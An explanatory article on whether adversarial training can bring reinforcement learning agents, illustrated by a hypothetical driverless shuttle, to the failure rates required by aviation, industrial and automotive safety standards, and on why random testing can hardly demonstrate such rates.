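# Adversarial training and the failure rates of reinforcement learning agents in safety-critical use

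## What a failure rate is and what adversarial training tries to change

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software, called an agent, observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number, the reward, that is higher when things go well. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and in most current systems that rule is a neural network with many adjustable weights. An episode is one run of the agent, from a starting situation to an end or a time limit. Training runs many episodes and shifts the weights towards behaviour that earned more reward. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual aim as finding the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, with later rewards discounted somewhat.

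In adversarial training, an adversary picks situations or disturbances that make the agent fail, and the agent then trains on them. The adversary may be a person, a search program or a second trained agent. Engineers who want such agents to control vehicles or aircraft systems hope that this removes the rare failures that remain after ordinary training. It is uncertain whether it removes enough of them for sectors where almost no failures are acceptable, or whether anyone could show that it had.

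### Failure as a yes-or-no event

Counting failures requires a definition of failure. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), a DeepMind study, defined it for two simulated tasks. In a car-racing game, a failure was any collision with a wall. For a humanoid figure that had to stay on its feet, a failure was its head sinking below 0.7 metres. Such definitions are crude, since a scrape counts as much as a wreck and a near miss doesn't count at all.

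Whether an episode ends in failure depends partly on the starting situation, x, which a tester can choose: the shape of the track, or the pose in which the humanoid begins. Everything else that chance decides goes under the letter Z, and the tester neither sees nor controls it. Write c(x, Z) = 1 if the episode ends in failure and 0 if it does not. The failure rate is then

p = E[c(X, Z)]

where E stands for the average and X is a random draw from the operating distribution, that is, from the situations of real use in the proportions in which they occur. Suppose an agent fails in half of the episodes that begin at a certain icy bend, and one episode in 10,000 begins there. The bend contributes 1 in 20,000 to p.

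The failure rate p therefore depends on both the agent and its environment. The same network has a different failure rate in a city centre than on a quiet campus, even though its weights are the same. A low p also doesn't guarantee that any particular episode will avoid failure. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about a related method, in which designers limit the expected "cost" of a run. The limit applies to the average, so a single run can exceed it. If the cost is 1 for a failed episode and 0 for any other, the expected cost is p.

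König, Marton and colleagues (2026) argue in *VESPA* that a low failure rate, or any other probabilistic guarantee, is not good enough for safety-critical use. They want a proof that no permitted starting situation leads to a violation. But their proofs need a known model of the environment and cover a limited number of steps. Nobody can write down the surroundings of a vehicle in mixed traffic as equations, so a very low failure rate seems the more realistic demand there.

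### The shuttle

Suppose a trained agent drives a small driverless shuttle, an episode is one minute of driving, and a failure is a collision. The agent fails once in 100,000 episodes. At sixty episodes an hour, its failure rate is 6 in 10,000 per hour, or one collision in roughly 1,700 hours. The safety analysis for the sector sets a target rate of 1 in 10 million per hour, or one failure in 600 million episodes. The agent therefore fails 6,000 times as often as the target allows.

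A fleet of a hundred such shuttles, each driving ten hours a day, would have a collision about once every two days. At the target rate, it would have one every 27 years.

The starting figure is plausible, and an agent like the shuttle's is good by the standards of the research field. The median humanoid agent that Uesato and colleagues tested fell once in 110,000 episodes, after training for fewer than 300,000.

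### The adversary in the training loop

Training an agent on its failures as they happen works where failures are common. In *Arrive and Survive* (2026), simulated agents had to reach goals, and their only information about safety was whether they had failed. They learned to survive longer and reach more goals, with the largest gains among the humanoids, which fall easily. The shuttle would fail only once in 100,000 episodes, which would give it little to learn from. An adversary can be used to produce failures more often than ordinary driving does.

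The standard mathematical form is a contest. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, a survey of the field, give it in several equivalent versions, of which the simplest is

max over π of ( min over ξ in B of E[R(τ)] )

Here π is the agent's policy, ξ is the adversary, B is the set of disturbances open to the adversary, and R(τ) is the return of the run τ that results when the policy runs against the adversary. For any given policy, the adversary makes the expected return as low as it can using disturbances in B. The designer wants the policy for which that lowest value is highest.

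In tasks of realistic size, the inner minimum cannot be computed exactly, so researchers approximate it. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained two networks, an agent and an adversary. They held the adversary fixed while the agent improved, then did the reverse, and repeated the cycle. The adversary's reward was the negative of the agent's. Recent work such as *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) still starts from this zero-sum game.

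The effect of adversarial training depends heavily on the size of B. Pinto and colleagues point out that with an adversary of zero strength, the method is ordinary reinforcement learning, and with an unreasonably strong one, the agent can never do its task. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a narrow bridge. If there is another route at little extra cost, attacks near the bridge teach the agent to take it. If the bridge is the only way across, strong attacks on it make the task unsolvable and leave the agent nothing to learn from. A shuttle trained against pedestrians who can appear at any moment, too close for it to stop, will learn to stay parked.

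The formula does not include the failure rate p. It concerns return under the worst disturbance in B, while p is the rate of failure averaged over the operating distribution. If even the worst disturbance in B never causes a failure, and B contains everything that happens in service, then p is zero. Both conditions are hard to meet, partly because training may produce a weak adversary. *Keep on Going* (2025), on the movement of humanoid robots, describes how an attacker in the zero-sum game may stop improving, so that the robot becomes very good at resisting a weak opponent. The remedy there was to reward the attacker for the robot's safety failures as well as for its loss of performance. Adversarial training therefore affects p indirectly, and how much it lowers p can only be determined by measurement.

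### Where the adversary can act

An adversary can tamper with what the agent observes without changing the world itself. For example, noise in the shuttle's laser scanner can hide a cyclist. Schott and colleagues note in their 2024 survey that such tampering does harm only if it changes the agent's decision.

The adversary can also act on the physics. Pinto and colleagues let theirs push on a simulated hopping robot's foot, reasoning that an error in the simulator, such as the wrong friction, amounts to an unexpected force. For the shuttle, such disturbances would be gusts, ice and worn brakes. They change what actually happens from that point in the episode onward, whatever the agent decides.

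The remaining place is the scenario: the road layout, the starting positions, and the behaviour of other road users or, in a game, other players. The racing agent of Uesato and colleagues had trouble with the shape of the track. Classifications treat the scenario differently. The 2024 survey counts the positions and speeds of other vehicles as part of the physics, while Wu and colleagues list five targets: the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) mentions a separate literature on opponents whose behaviour destabilises other agents.

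When estimating the failure rate p, it helps to separate scenarios that could arise in ordinary use from artificial ones. Uesato and colleagues restricted their adversary to the distribution of situations on which the agent trained, so any failure it found could occur in ordinary use and counted towards p. A pattern of scanner noise optimised against one particular network may never occur in a thousand years of driving. Training against it may still help, but the effect on p is unknown.

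However, someone may produce the pattern on purpose. In *The Faults in Our π\*s*, Behzadan and Munir (2018) distinguish safety, which concerns the agent's own bad behaviour, from security, which concerns a deliberate attacker. They observe that an attacker who manipulates the sensors can force even a provably safe navigation policy into collisions. How often that happens depends on people's intentions and can't be found in records of past traffic, so a failure rate over normal operation leaves it out.

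### Average reward, attack success rate and failure rate

Research papers report average reward or attack success rate far more often than p, but neither is a substitute for it. The attack success rate is the share of an adversary's attempts that make the agent fail. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines this rate for attacks on generative AI systems, but its main point also applies to reinforcement learning agents. The rate estimates a probability that depends on which attacks the tester draws, under what conditions, and what counts as success. It also depends on how many tries make up one attempt. If each try succeeds 40% of the time, an adversary with ten independent tries succeeds in over 99% of its attempts against the same agent.

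The shuttle example continues here with more invented numbers. The shuttle's designers reward progress and comfort, deduct 1,000 points for a collision, and see an average of 90 points per episode. Of every 100 collisions in service, 90 come from late braking on wet roads, 4 from cyclists who emerge from behind parked vans at dusk, and 6 from other causes. The cyclist situation arises once in a million episodes, and the agent fails in 40% of the episodes where it does. A test team attacks the agent by repeatedly staging that situation. The table shows the effects of three changes to the agent.

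| Change to the agent | Average reward | Attack success rate | Failures per 10 million episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.00 | 40% | 100 |
| Smoother driving, but twice as many collisions | 90.99 | 40% | 200 |
| Training on the staged cyclists | 90.00 | 2% | 96 |
| Repair of the wet-road braking | 90.01 | 40% | 10 |

Smoother driving produces the best average reward but doubles the failure rate. Training on the staged cyclists cuts the attack success rate to a twentieth of its original value but lowers the failure rate by only 4%. The braking repair removes nine tenths of all collisions but barely changes the average reward or the attack success rate. A larger deduction for collisions would not make the average reward a reliable measure of safety, because a test in which no collision happens to occur includes no deduction, whatever its size.

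Real agents show the same separation. König and colleagues examined six policies for CartPole, a standard task in which a cart must keep a pole upright. The reward fully covers safety, since the agent earns a point for every step until the pole falls or the cart leaves its track. All six policies had nearly the maximum average return, yet the verification program could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps. That alone is weak evidence that the policies are unsafe, because the program is conservative and can raise false alarms. But the researchers found actual failures for two of the six policies, one of which failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting positions. A test of 1,000 episodes would have about one chance in 8,000 of including such a start.

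Uesato and colleagues saved 50 versions of a humanoid agent at even intervals during training and measured how often each one fell. Average return usually rises fairly steadily during training, but the agent's reliability did not. Choosing the final version would have been a poor way to get a robust agent.

### Lowering the rate and showing that it is low

People hope that adversarial training lowers p and that someone can show p is below the target. These are separate claims, and evidence for one can easily be mistaken for evidence for the other.

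Some evidence suggests that training lowers p. When Uesato and colleagues trained their racing agent on tracks with sharper turns than it would meet in the test, its failure probability fell roughly twentyfold. They describe this as a hand-made form of adversarial training. It was a side result in a paper about testing, on one simulated task, but the reduction was in p itself, measured over the relevant distribution. A cut of the same size would bring the shuttle to 3 failures in 100,000 hours, which is 300 times the target rate. Three such cuts in total would theoretically be enough, but the experiment gives no evidence that the second would be as easy to achieve as the first.

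Showing that p is low gets harder as the agent gets better. The racing agents still hit a wall about once in 1,000 episodes in the median case, so a reduction was easy to see. Of the 50 humanoid versions, 36 never fell in random testing, which left no way to choose among them. The researchers then ran 160,000 episodes on every version, which took 231 days of processor time, and only two of the 50 never fell. At least 34 of the 36 versions that had not fallen earlier therefore do sometimes fall.

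## Setting the target: the failure rates that safety-critical sectors demand

The worse the harm a failure can do, the rarer it has to be. Standards and regulators usually express the limits in powers of ten. A limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour allows one failure in 100,000 hours, and 10⁻⁷ per hour, the shuttle's target, allows one in 10 million.

### The published limits

IEC 61508, a standard for electronic safety systems from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), sets the most general limits. The machinery, process and nuclear industries have their own versions of it. Its limits apply to safety functions, which are single protective tasks such as closing a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Developers assign each function one of four safety integrity levels, of which level 4 is the strictest. The table below uses figures from IEC (1997), a draft of the first edition.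 Developers today work from the second edition, published in 2010, and according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*, a third should follow in early 2027.

For large aircraft, the limits appear in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration. They apply to failure conditions, which are effects on the aircraft and the people in or near it, whatever part or combination of parts is at fault. A major condition significantly reduces safety margins and may injure people. A hazardous one may kill or seriously injure a small number of people other than the flight crew. A catastrophic one kills two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The limits are average rates per flight hour, and for hazardous and catastrophic conditions, a calculated rate of up to three times the limit can still comply.

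The European Union's regulation on fully automated vehicles requires manufacturers to show that their driving systems are free from unreasonable risk. Each manufacturer chooses its own numerical criterion, but the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) points out in its guidance that a footnote in the regulation gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an example.

| Sector and class | Limit per hour of operation | Limit per demand | What counts |
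|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic safety systems, level 1 | below 10⁻⁵ | below 10⁻¹ | dangerous failure of one safety function |
| Electronic safety systems, level 2 | below 10⁻⁶ | below 10⁻² | same |
| Electronic safety systems, level 3 | below 10⁻⁷ | below 10⁻³ | same |
| Electronic safety systems, level 4 | below 10⁻⁸ | below 10⁻⁴ | same |
| Large aircraft, major | about 10⁻⁵ | none | one failure condition |
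| Large aircraft, hazardous | about 10⁻⁷ | none | one failure condition |
| Large aircraft, catastrophic | about 10⁻⁹ | none | one failure condition |
| Automated road vehicles, EU example | 10⁻⁷ | none | deaths, for the whole driving system |

A demand is an occasion when a protective system has to act. The hourly limits suit a system that works all the time, such as the shuttle's agent, and the limits per demand suit one that acts only occasionally, such as an emergency brake. An engineer converts a rate per demand to an hourly rate by multiplying it by the number of demands per hour. A brake that fails on one in 1,000 demands, and is needed once every 100 hours, fails once in 100,000 hours on average.

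The IEC does not let developers claim a failure rate lower than 10⁻⁹ per hour for a single system. The 1997 text describes this as the lowest rate that relatively complex systems, including programmable ones, could achieve at the time.

### Hardware, functions and software

A safety function can fail because a part breaks or because its design contains a mistake. The limits cover both, since safety integrity, as IEC (2022) describes it, includes random hardware failures and "systematic" ones, such as those of software. But IEC accepts in the 1997 text that, to show that a function meets its limit, engineers can calculate a failure rate only for the hardware. For systematic failures they have to rely on qualitative techniques and judgement.

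The difference is justified because relays wear out at a rate that can be estimated from records of thousands of them, whereas a program doesn't wear out. A program that contains a mistake repeats it whenever the triggering input occurs, so its failure rate depends on how often that happens. A trained network with fixed weights resembles a program in this respect. It has a real failure rate p, but that rate can't be looked up in a table of component reliabilities.

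Aviation takes a similar approach. The FAA notes that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible, because nobody can determine every state the system might enter, or impractical, because it would take too many tests. Developers may instead use development assurance, which means defining and checking the requirements and verifying that the design meets them, with more rigour where a malfunction would do more harm. The aircraft function must meet the probability limit, while the software inside it is developed to an assigned level of rigour.

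Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, give the example of a neural network that identifies which lamp is connected to an aircraft's computer. If it detects no lamps in the cabin lighting, there is no effect on safety, because the emergency lighting is bright enough. The same failure in the emergency lighting is hazardous. The network therefore needs the highest level of development rigour, A, for emergency lighting and a much lower one, D, for cabin lighting. The researchers also found that existing standards don't fit machine learning well, partly because data rather than written requirements specify what a network does.

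None of these documents simply requires that a neural network fail no more than once in a billion hours. The next edition of IEC 61508 seems unlikely to change this. Genorma's catalogue entry, *IEC 61508-1 ED3*, lists a clarification on artificial intelligence among the changes, but the related requirements concern only hazard and risk analysis. Voting on the text it describes is due to close in November 2026.

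European road regulation comes closest to requiring a rate like p. JRC separates three sources of remaining risk in an automated vehicle. The first is hardware and electronic failures, which fall under the standard ISO 26262 and which engineers have long-established methods for evaluating. The second is deliberate attacks, for which there is little experience so far. The third is "functional insufficiency", covered by ISO 21448, in which the system handles a situation badly although nothing has broken and nobody has interfered. The shuttle's late braking on wet roads is an example. JRC describes several ways to estimate this third risk numerically and recommends combining the result with qualitative arguments. A numerical target for the shuttle's agent therefore makes sense, although meeting it would not be enough to win approval.

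### The comparison with one in a billion

Aviation sets stricter limits for more severe failures. The limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, which people often compare with a trained agent's failure rate, applies only to the worst class. The shuttle's agent fails 6 times per 10,000 hours, which is 600,000 times that limit. If its failures were only major in the aviation sense, the limit would be 10⁻⁵ per hour, and the agent would exceed it by a factor of 60. A shuttle failure that kills one pedestrian corresponds most closely to the hazardous class, which has a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour. The agent's rate is 6,000 times that limit.

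The 10⁻⁹ limit is a share of a larger limit for all of an aircraft's systems. The International Federation of Airworthiness gives the general objective as less than one accident per 10 million hours from those systems together, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. If a typical large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that total, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. An agent whose mistakes could cause ten of those conditions would have to meet ten such limits.

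Even a measured failure rate of 10⁻⁹ would not be enough for an aircraft. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. An agent that alone controls a function the aircraft depends on would seem to break this rule, however low its failure rate. The FAA also treats its figures as guidelines and generally does not accept a calculation alone as proof that a catastrophic condition is improbable enough.

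The comparison is still useful for ruling agents out. If nothing catches an agent's dangerous mistakes, the function it controls fails at least as often as the agent does. An unprotected agent that fails 6 times in 10,000 hours cannot meet a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour, however carefully its developers worked. An agent that failed only once in 10 million hours would pass this test but would still have to pass others.

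### Human drivers as the benchmark

A target can also be based on human performance at the same task. Under the EU regulation, manufacturers are to consider accident records and the performance of competent and careful drivers, where data exist. The example of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour comes from aggregated European accident data. JRC warns that those data do not isolate careful drivers, so the figure reflects average driving, presumably including drunk and exhausted drivers. It adds that the public may tolerate fewer crashes from automated vehicles than from ordinary ones, and suggests that manufacturers tighten their criteria over time.

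Estimates of human drivers' overall crash rate vary widely. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) cites one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres in the United States and one crash per 24,800 kilometres in San Francisco, a rate about 32 times higher. City streets are harder to drive than the national mix of roads, but differing definitions of a crash probably also contribute to the gap, since drivers do not report every minor collision to the police.

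Whether the shuttle crashes less often than human drivers depends on which of these estimates is used. At the shuttle's speed, assumed to average 20 kilometres an hour, a driver with the national crash rate would go 40,000 hours between crashes, and one with the San Francisco rate would go 1,240. The shuttle goes about 1,700 hours, so it crashes a little less often than the San Francisco benchmark but 24 times as often as the national one. Anyone who claims that an agent drives better than people should therefore specify the drivers, roads and types of crash being compared.

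Death rates avoid some of the problems with minor collisions, but deaths are rare, and JRC notes that data on the most severe events are scarce. Accident records are also hard to break down to match the roads, weather and traffic in which a particular vehicle will operate, and databases record severity in different ways. A manufacturer can use deaths, injuries, collisions or impact energy as its measure, but in each case it must show that its vehicle is no less safe than similar services in the same surroundings.

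Current learned drivers suggest that even human reliability is a demanding target. Cornelisse and colleagues trained simulated road users on nine-second recordings of traffic. In 10,000 new scenes, an average of 0.44% of the agents in a scene collided. If those scenes were typical of driving, that would amount to nearly two collisions per vehicle per hour. The scenes are not a random sample of driving, and the agents had no memory and only a partial view of their surroundings, but the people in the original recordings rarely or never collided. Cornelisse and colleagues consider state-of-the-art driving agents trained by reinforcement learning far less reliable than humans.

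### Dividing a target among components

Engineers have to turn a target for a whole vehicle into targets for its parts, and they usually do this with a fault tree. The event to avoid goes at the top, and the events that could cause it go below. If any one cause is enough, engineers join the causes with an OR gate and add their rates. If the top event needs all the causes at once, they use an AND gate and multiply the probabilities, provided that the causes are independent.

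The shuttle's designers begin with the European example of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. They assume, cautiously, that every second collision kills one person. The vehicle may then have at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ collisions per hour. Two branches lead up to a collision through an OR gate:

- the equipment fails, for instance the brakes, the steering or the power supply: 10⁻⁷ per hour
- the equipment works, but the agent drives into something: 10⁻⁷ per hour

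The second branch, the agent's target of 1 in 10 million per hour, depends on the assumed share of collisions that are fatal. If only one collision in 20 were fatal, the target would be 1 in a million per hour, and the agent would exceed it by a factor of 600 instead of 6,000. The equal split between agent and equipment matters much less. Even if the equipment never failed and the agent got the entire allowance, its limit would only double.

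An AND gate can relax a target far more. In an FAA example, a catastrophe requires two failures, one of which may go unnoticed for a while. If the hidden fault is present a thousandth of the time, the other part may fail once in a million hours, because 10⁻⁶ × 1/1,000 = 10⁻⁹. For the shuttle, the second part could be a separate emergency brake that acts when the agent is about to hit something. To reduce collisions from 6 in 10,000 hours to 1 in 10 million, the brake could fail in at most one in 6,000 of those cases. The shuttle currently has no such brake, so its agent must meet the full target.

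With such a brake, the designers might also get less credit for improving the agent than they expect. IEC's 1997 text distinguishes safety systems from ordinary control systems that rely on separate protection. The developer of an ordinary control system may not claim a rate below one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and must support even that claim with operating experience, a recognised reliability analysis or industry data. Suppose adversarial training reduced the failure rate of the shuttle's agent to one in a million hours. Unless the designers developed the agent as a safety system and met the requirements for one, they could claim only one failure in 100,000 hours, and the brake would still have to work in 99 of every 100 emergencies.

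The multiplication also fails if the agent and the brake tend to fail together. IEC lets a developer treat two systems as independent from the start only if they work in different ways, use different types of equipment, share no parts or services whose failure could endanger both, have separate operating, maintenance and test procedures, and are physically apart. Otherwise the developer needs an analysis showing that joint failures are rare enough. An emergency brake that used the agent's laser scanner would miss a cyclist whenever the scanner did. If a shared cause also made the brake fail in one of every 100 agent failures, the shuttle would have at least 6 collisions in a million hours, sixty times the agent's target, even if the brake worked in the other 99.

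## Counting failures: what random testing can and cannot show

The most direct way to check the shuttle's agent against its target is to run it in situations drawn from the operating distribution and count the collisions. Random testing exposes a bad agent quickly. The present agent, which fails 6 times in 10,000 hours, has a 95% chance of colliding at least once within 5,000 hours, which a hundred shuttles driving ten hours a day would cover in five days. Showing that a much better agent meets the target takes far longer.

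### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the agent fails with probability p in every episode, whatever happened in the others. It then gets through n episodes without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely such a clean record becomes. By convention, testers reject any value of p that would have given their clean record a chance below 5%. The highest value they cannot reject satisfies

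(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After n independent runs without a failure, a tester can claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This confidence level means that an agent with a higher rate would complete n runs without a failure at most one time in 20, not that the claim has a 95% probability of being true.

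Even in research simulations, the required n can exceed the number of training episodes, as it did for the median humanoid agent of Uesato and colleagues. A tester would need 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing that agent fall.

The shuttle's target is one failure in 600 million episodes, so its designers need 1.8 billion episodes without a collision, or 30 million hours of driving. A hundred shuttles would take 82 years driving ten hours a day, or 34 years driving around the clock. A simulator running a hundred times faster than real time would also take 34 years, but a thousand copies would finish in under two weeks, provided that simulated hours count as evidence about real streets.

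An agent can meet the target and still fail this test. Cutting the shuttle's failure rate twentyfold three times would bring it to 7.5 failures per 100 million hours, which is within the target. But that agent would still collide two or three times, on average, in 30 million hours, and would have only about a one in ten chance of finishing the test without a collision. Even an agent ten times better than the target would fail about a quarter of the time.

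### A failure during the test

One collision lengthens the test, though it doesn't prove that the agent misses its target. The tester now has to find the n at which the probability of zero or one failures falls to 5%. The table gives the results for a fleet of a hundred shuttles driving ten hours a day.

| Collisions during the test | Hours needed for 95% confidence | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
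| 0 | 30 million | 82 years |
| 1 | 47 million | 130 years |
| 2 | 63 million | 172 years |
| 3 | 78 million | 212 years |

The designers have to choose a row before they start testing. Suppose they plan for 30 million hours without a collision, but one occurs and they decide to continue to 47 million. An agent that fails at exactly the target rate then has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to nearly 8%.

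The best-known figures on self-driving cars come from the same kind of arithmetic, in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the US research institute RAND. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet must drive to show that it is at least as safe as American drivers, who caused 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles in 2013. They assumed a fleet of a hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour.

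The table gives the distance and the driving time for each claim, at 95% confidence.

| What the fleet counts | To show a rate no higher than the human one, if no failure occurs | To measure its own rate to within 20% | To show a rate lower than the human one, if it is in truth 20% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 275 million miles, 12.5 years | 8.8 billion miles, 400 years | 11 billion miles, 500 years |
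| Reported injuries | 3.9 million miles, 2 months | 125 million miles, 5.7 years | 161 million miles, 7.3 years |
| Reported crashes | 1.6 million miles, 1 month | 51 million miles, 2.3 years | 65 million miles, 3 years |

The last column also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Smaller improvements take more miles to detect, and an improvement of 5% would take 215 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot show that their cars cause fewer deaths by test driving alone, although they can learn something useful about crashes from it.

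The time needed depends on the size of the fleet. Two thousand cars would cover the 275 million miles in about seven and a half months. A larger fleet doesn't reduce the number of miles required, however, and 275 million may be too few, because Kalra and Paddock treated the human death rate as exactly known. The rate changes over time, falling from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a car that matches the drivers of one year may be worse than those of a later year.

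### What the count takes for granted

The bound of 3/n assumes that test episodes are independent, but consecutive minutes of driving share the same weather, street and brake condition. Separate shuttles can also fail together, for example by sliding at the same junction on an icy morning. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, account for this dependence with a second unknown, the probability that a run fails when the previous one did. If that probability were one half, failures would come in clusters with longer gaps between them. A record without failures would then be weaker evidence, and the shuttle would need about 3.6 billion episodes instead of 1.8 billion.

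Testers also have to recognise a failure when it happens. On public roads, a trained operator usually sits ready to take over from the software and prevent a collision that would have counted as a failure. Developers then have to work out from the recordings what the vehicle would have done without the operator. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, point out that such reconstructions depend on a model of the traffic and may not establish whether the vehicle would have crashed.

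Salako and Muhammad studied records that lack detail. A safety monitor can err by braking for nothing or by missing a real hazard, and a log may record that it erred but not how. They found that an assessor who tries to be careful by assuming the worst about the missing details can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

### The case against testing alone

By the early 1990s, engineers had already found the limits of failure counting with conventional software. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or an average time to failure of 10 billion hours. Testing one such computer would take an average of 1,141,550 years to produce a failure. Testing 10,000 at once would reduce that to 114 years, but a single failure would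 still be too few to estimate the failure rate well.

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, then examined possible ways around this problem. One is to repair each fault as it appears, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the curve. They did this with data from a program whose probability of failure per input fell from 98% after one repair to 0.08% after six. If the trend continued, the program would reach the aviation goal after 23 repairs, but the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years to appear.

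Testing faster than real time works better, but only for systems that act rarely. If each test takes a tenth of a second, testing is expected to take over a million years for a computer that receives ten inputs a second, and 16 months for one that receives one input a day. The shuttle's agent drives continuously and resembles the first computer, while an emergency brake is more like the second.

The shuttle will meet its collision target only if the brake fails in at most one emergency in 6,000. A team could show this with 95% confidence by testing the brake in 18,000 emergencies without a failure. They could stage that many on a test track, but the staged emergencies would have to resemble those the agent causes. The agent causes one about every 1,700 hours, so waiting for 18,000 of them would take about 30 million hours.

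Engineers also cannot calculate how often two programs will fail together by multiplying their failure rates, because this assumes that the programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli consider two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, both programs would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If the true figure were once in 10 million, a century of testing would probably include no joint failure to reveal the mistake. Independence is doubtful in practice. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program ran on a million inputs, and joint failures were far more frequent than independence predicts.

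Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why reliability improves more slowly as faults are removed. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first. The rest are harder to find, and removing each one helps less. In their data from a command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

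Despite these results, testing can still be useful for moderate targets, and standards bodies ask for it. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the IEC highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at the strictest integrity level, but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Evidence from before the test

The calculation of 30 million hours assumes that nothing is known about the agent before testing. Its designers would object that they already know a good deal from analysis, simulation and earlier systems. Bayesian statistics lets the assessor use this knowledge by starting with a probability for each possible failure rate, called the prior, and updating it with the test results.

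Littlewood and Strigini showed how little this helps an assessor who starts with no knowledge. After t hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another s hours is

t / (t + s)

If testing is the only evidence, a system that has run for some time without failure has an even chance of running that long again without failure. An assessor who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must therefore observe a billion first. After only 1,000 hours of testing, an assessor can conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours only if they essentially believed it before testing began.

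The prior therefore matters a great deal, but few engineers could honestly assign a probability to every possible failure rate. If they choose a convenient curve instead, its shape adds unjustified assumptions, and a test with few or no failures does little to correct them. Conservative Bayesian inference does not need the full curve. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) ask the assessor only for a limited statement, such as being 90% sure that the failure rate is no higher than some engineering goal. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method finds the one that leads to the lowest confidence after the test.

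Call the assessor's initial confidence θ, the engineering goal ε, and the higher rate that the test is meant to rule out p. If n hours pass without a failure, the worst prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p. Bayes' theorem then gives

confidence that the rate is at most p = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

For the shuttle, p is the target of 10⁻⁷ per hour. We assume the designers' engineering goal is ten times stricter, at 10⁻⁸ per hour. The table shows how long the agent must drive without a collision before the designers can be 95% sure it meets the target.

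| Initial confidence that the rate is at most 10⁻⁸ | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33 million | 90 years |
| 80% | 17 million | 47 years |
| 90% | 8.3 million | 23 years |
| 95% | none | none |

An initial confidence of 90% reduces the testing needed by almost three quarters. But the last row shows the problem with relying on initial confidence. Designers who start at 95% need no testing because they have already assumed what they wanted to show.

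The saving also disappears after the first collision. Zhao and colleagues require a floor, the lowest failure rate that current technology could achieve. If the floor for the shuttle is 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, the worst prior now puts its 90% there, because an almost perfect agent would hardly ever have the collision that the designers have just seen. The designers would then need 77 million hours in total, compared with 47 million without a prior.

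The conclusion then depends on where the 90% comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest evidence about simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by established methods, such as one that stops the vehicle, but the shuttle has no such subsystem. A track record is another possible source. By a formula in Littlewood and Strigini, an assessor who starts with no opinion about a development method and sees it succeed n times out of n should expect the next product to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight give 90%. But a success here means an agent that fails at most once in 100 million hours, and showing that would take 300 million failure-free hours for each of the eight. No developer has such a record for trained driving agents, so the 90% would have little support.

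Test evidence can also be used more modestly, to predict only the near future. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Bishop and colleagues on "confidence bootstrapping", in which a developer puts vehicles into service in stages and relies on conservative predictions for a limited period. After a million failure-free hours, even an assessor with no prior knowledge could give the shuttle fleet a 91% chance of completing its next 100,000 hours, or 100 days of fleet operation, without a collision. Such a prediction can justify continuing a trial, but it doesn't establish that the fleet meets the target rate.

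### Retraining and the loss of test evidence

All these calculations assume that the agent stays the same, but each round of adversarial training changes its weights and so produces a new policy with its own failure rate. The hours the old policy drove without a collision are evidence only about that policy. If the shuttle's designers collect 20 million failure-free hours, discover the problem with cyclists at dusk and retrain, they need an argument that the new policy is no worse than the old one before they can combine those hours with 10 million new ones.

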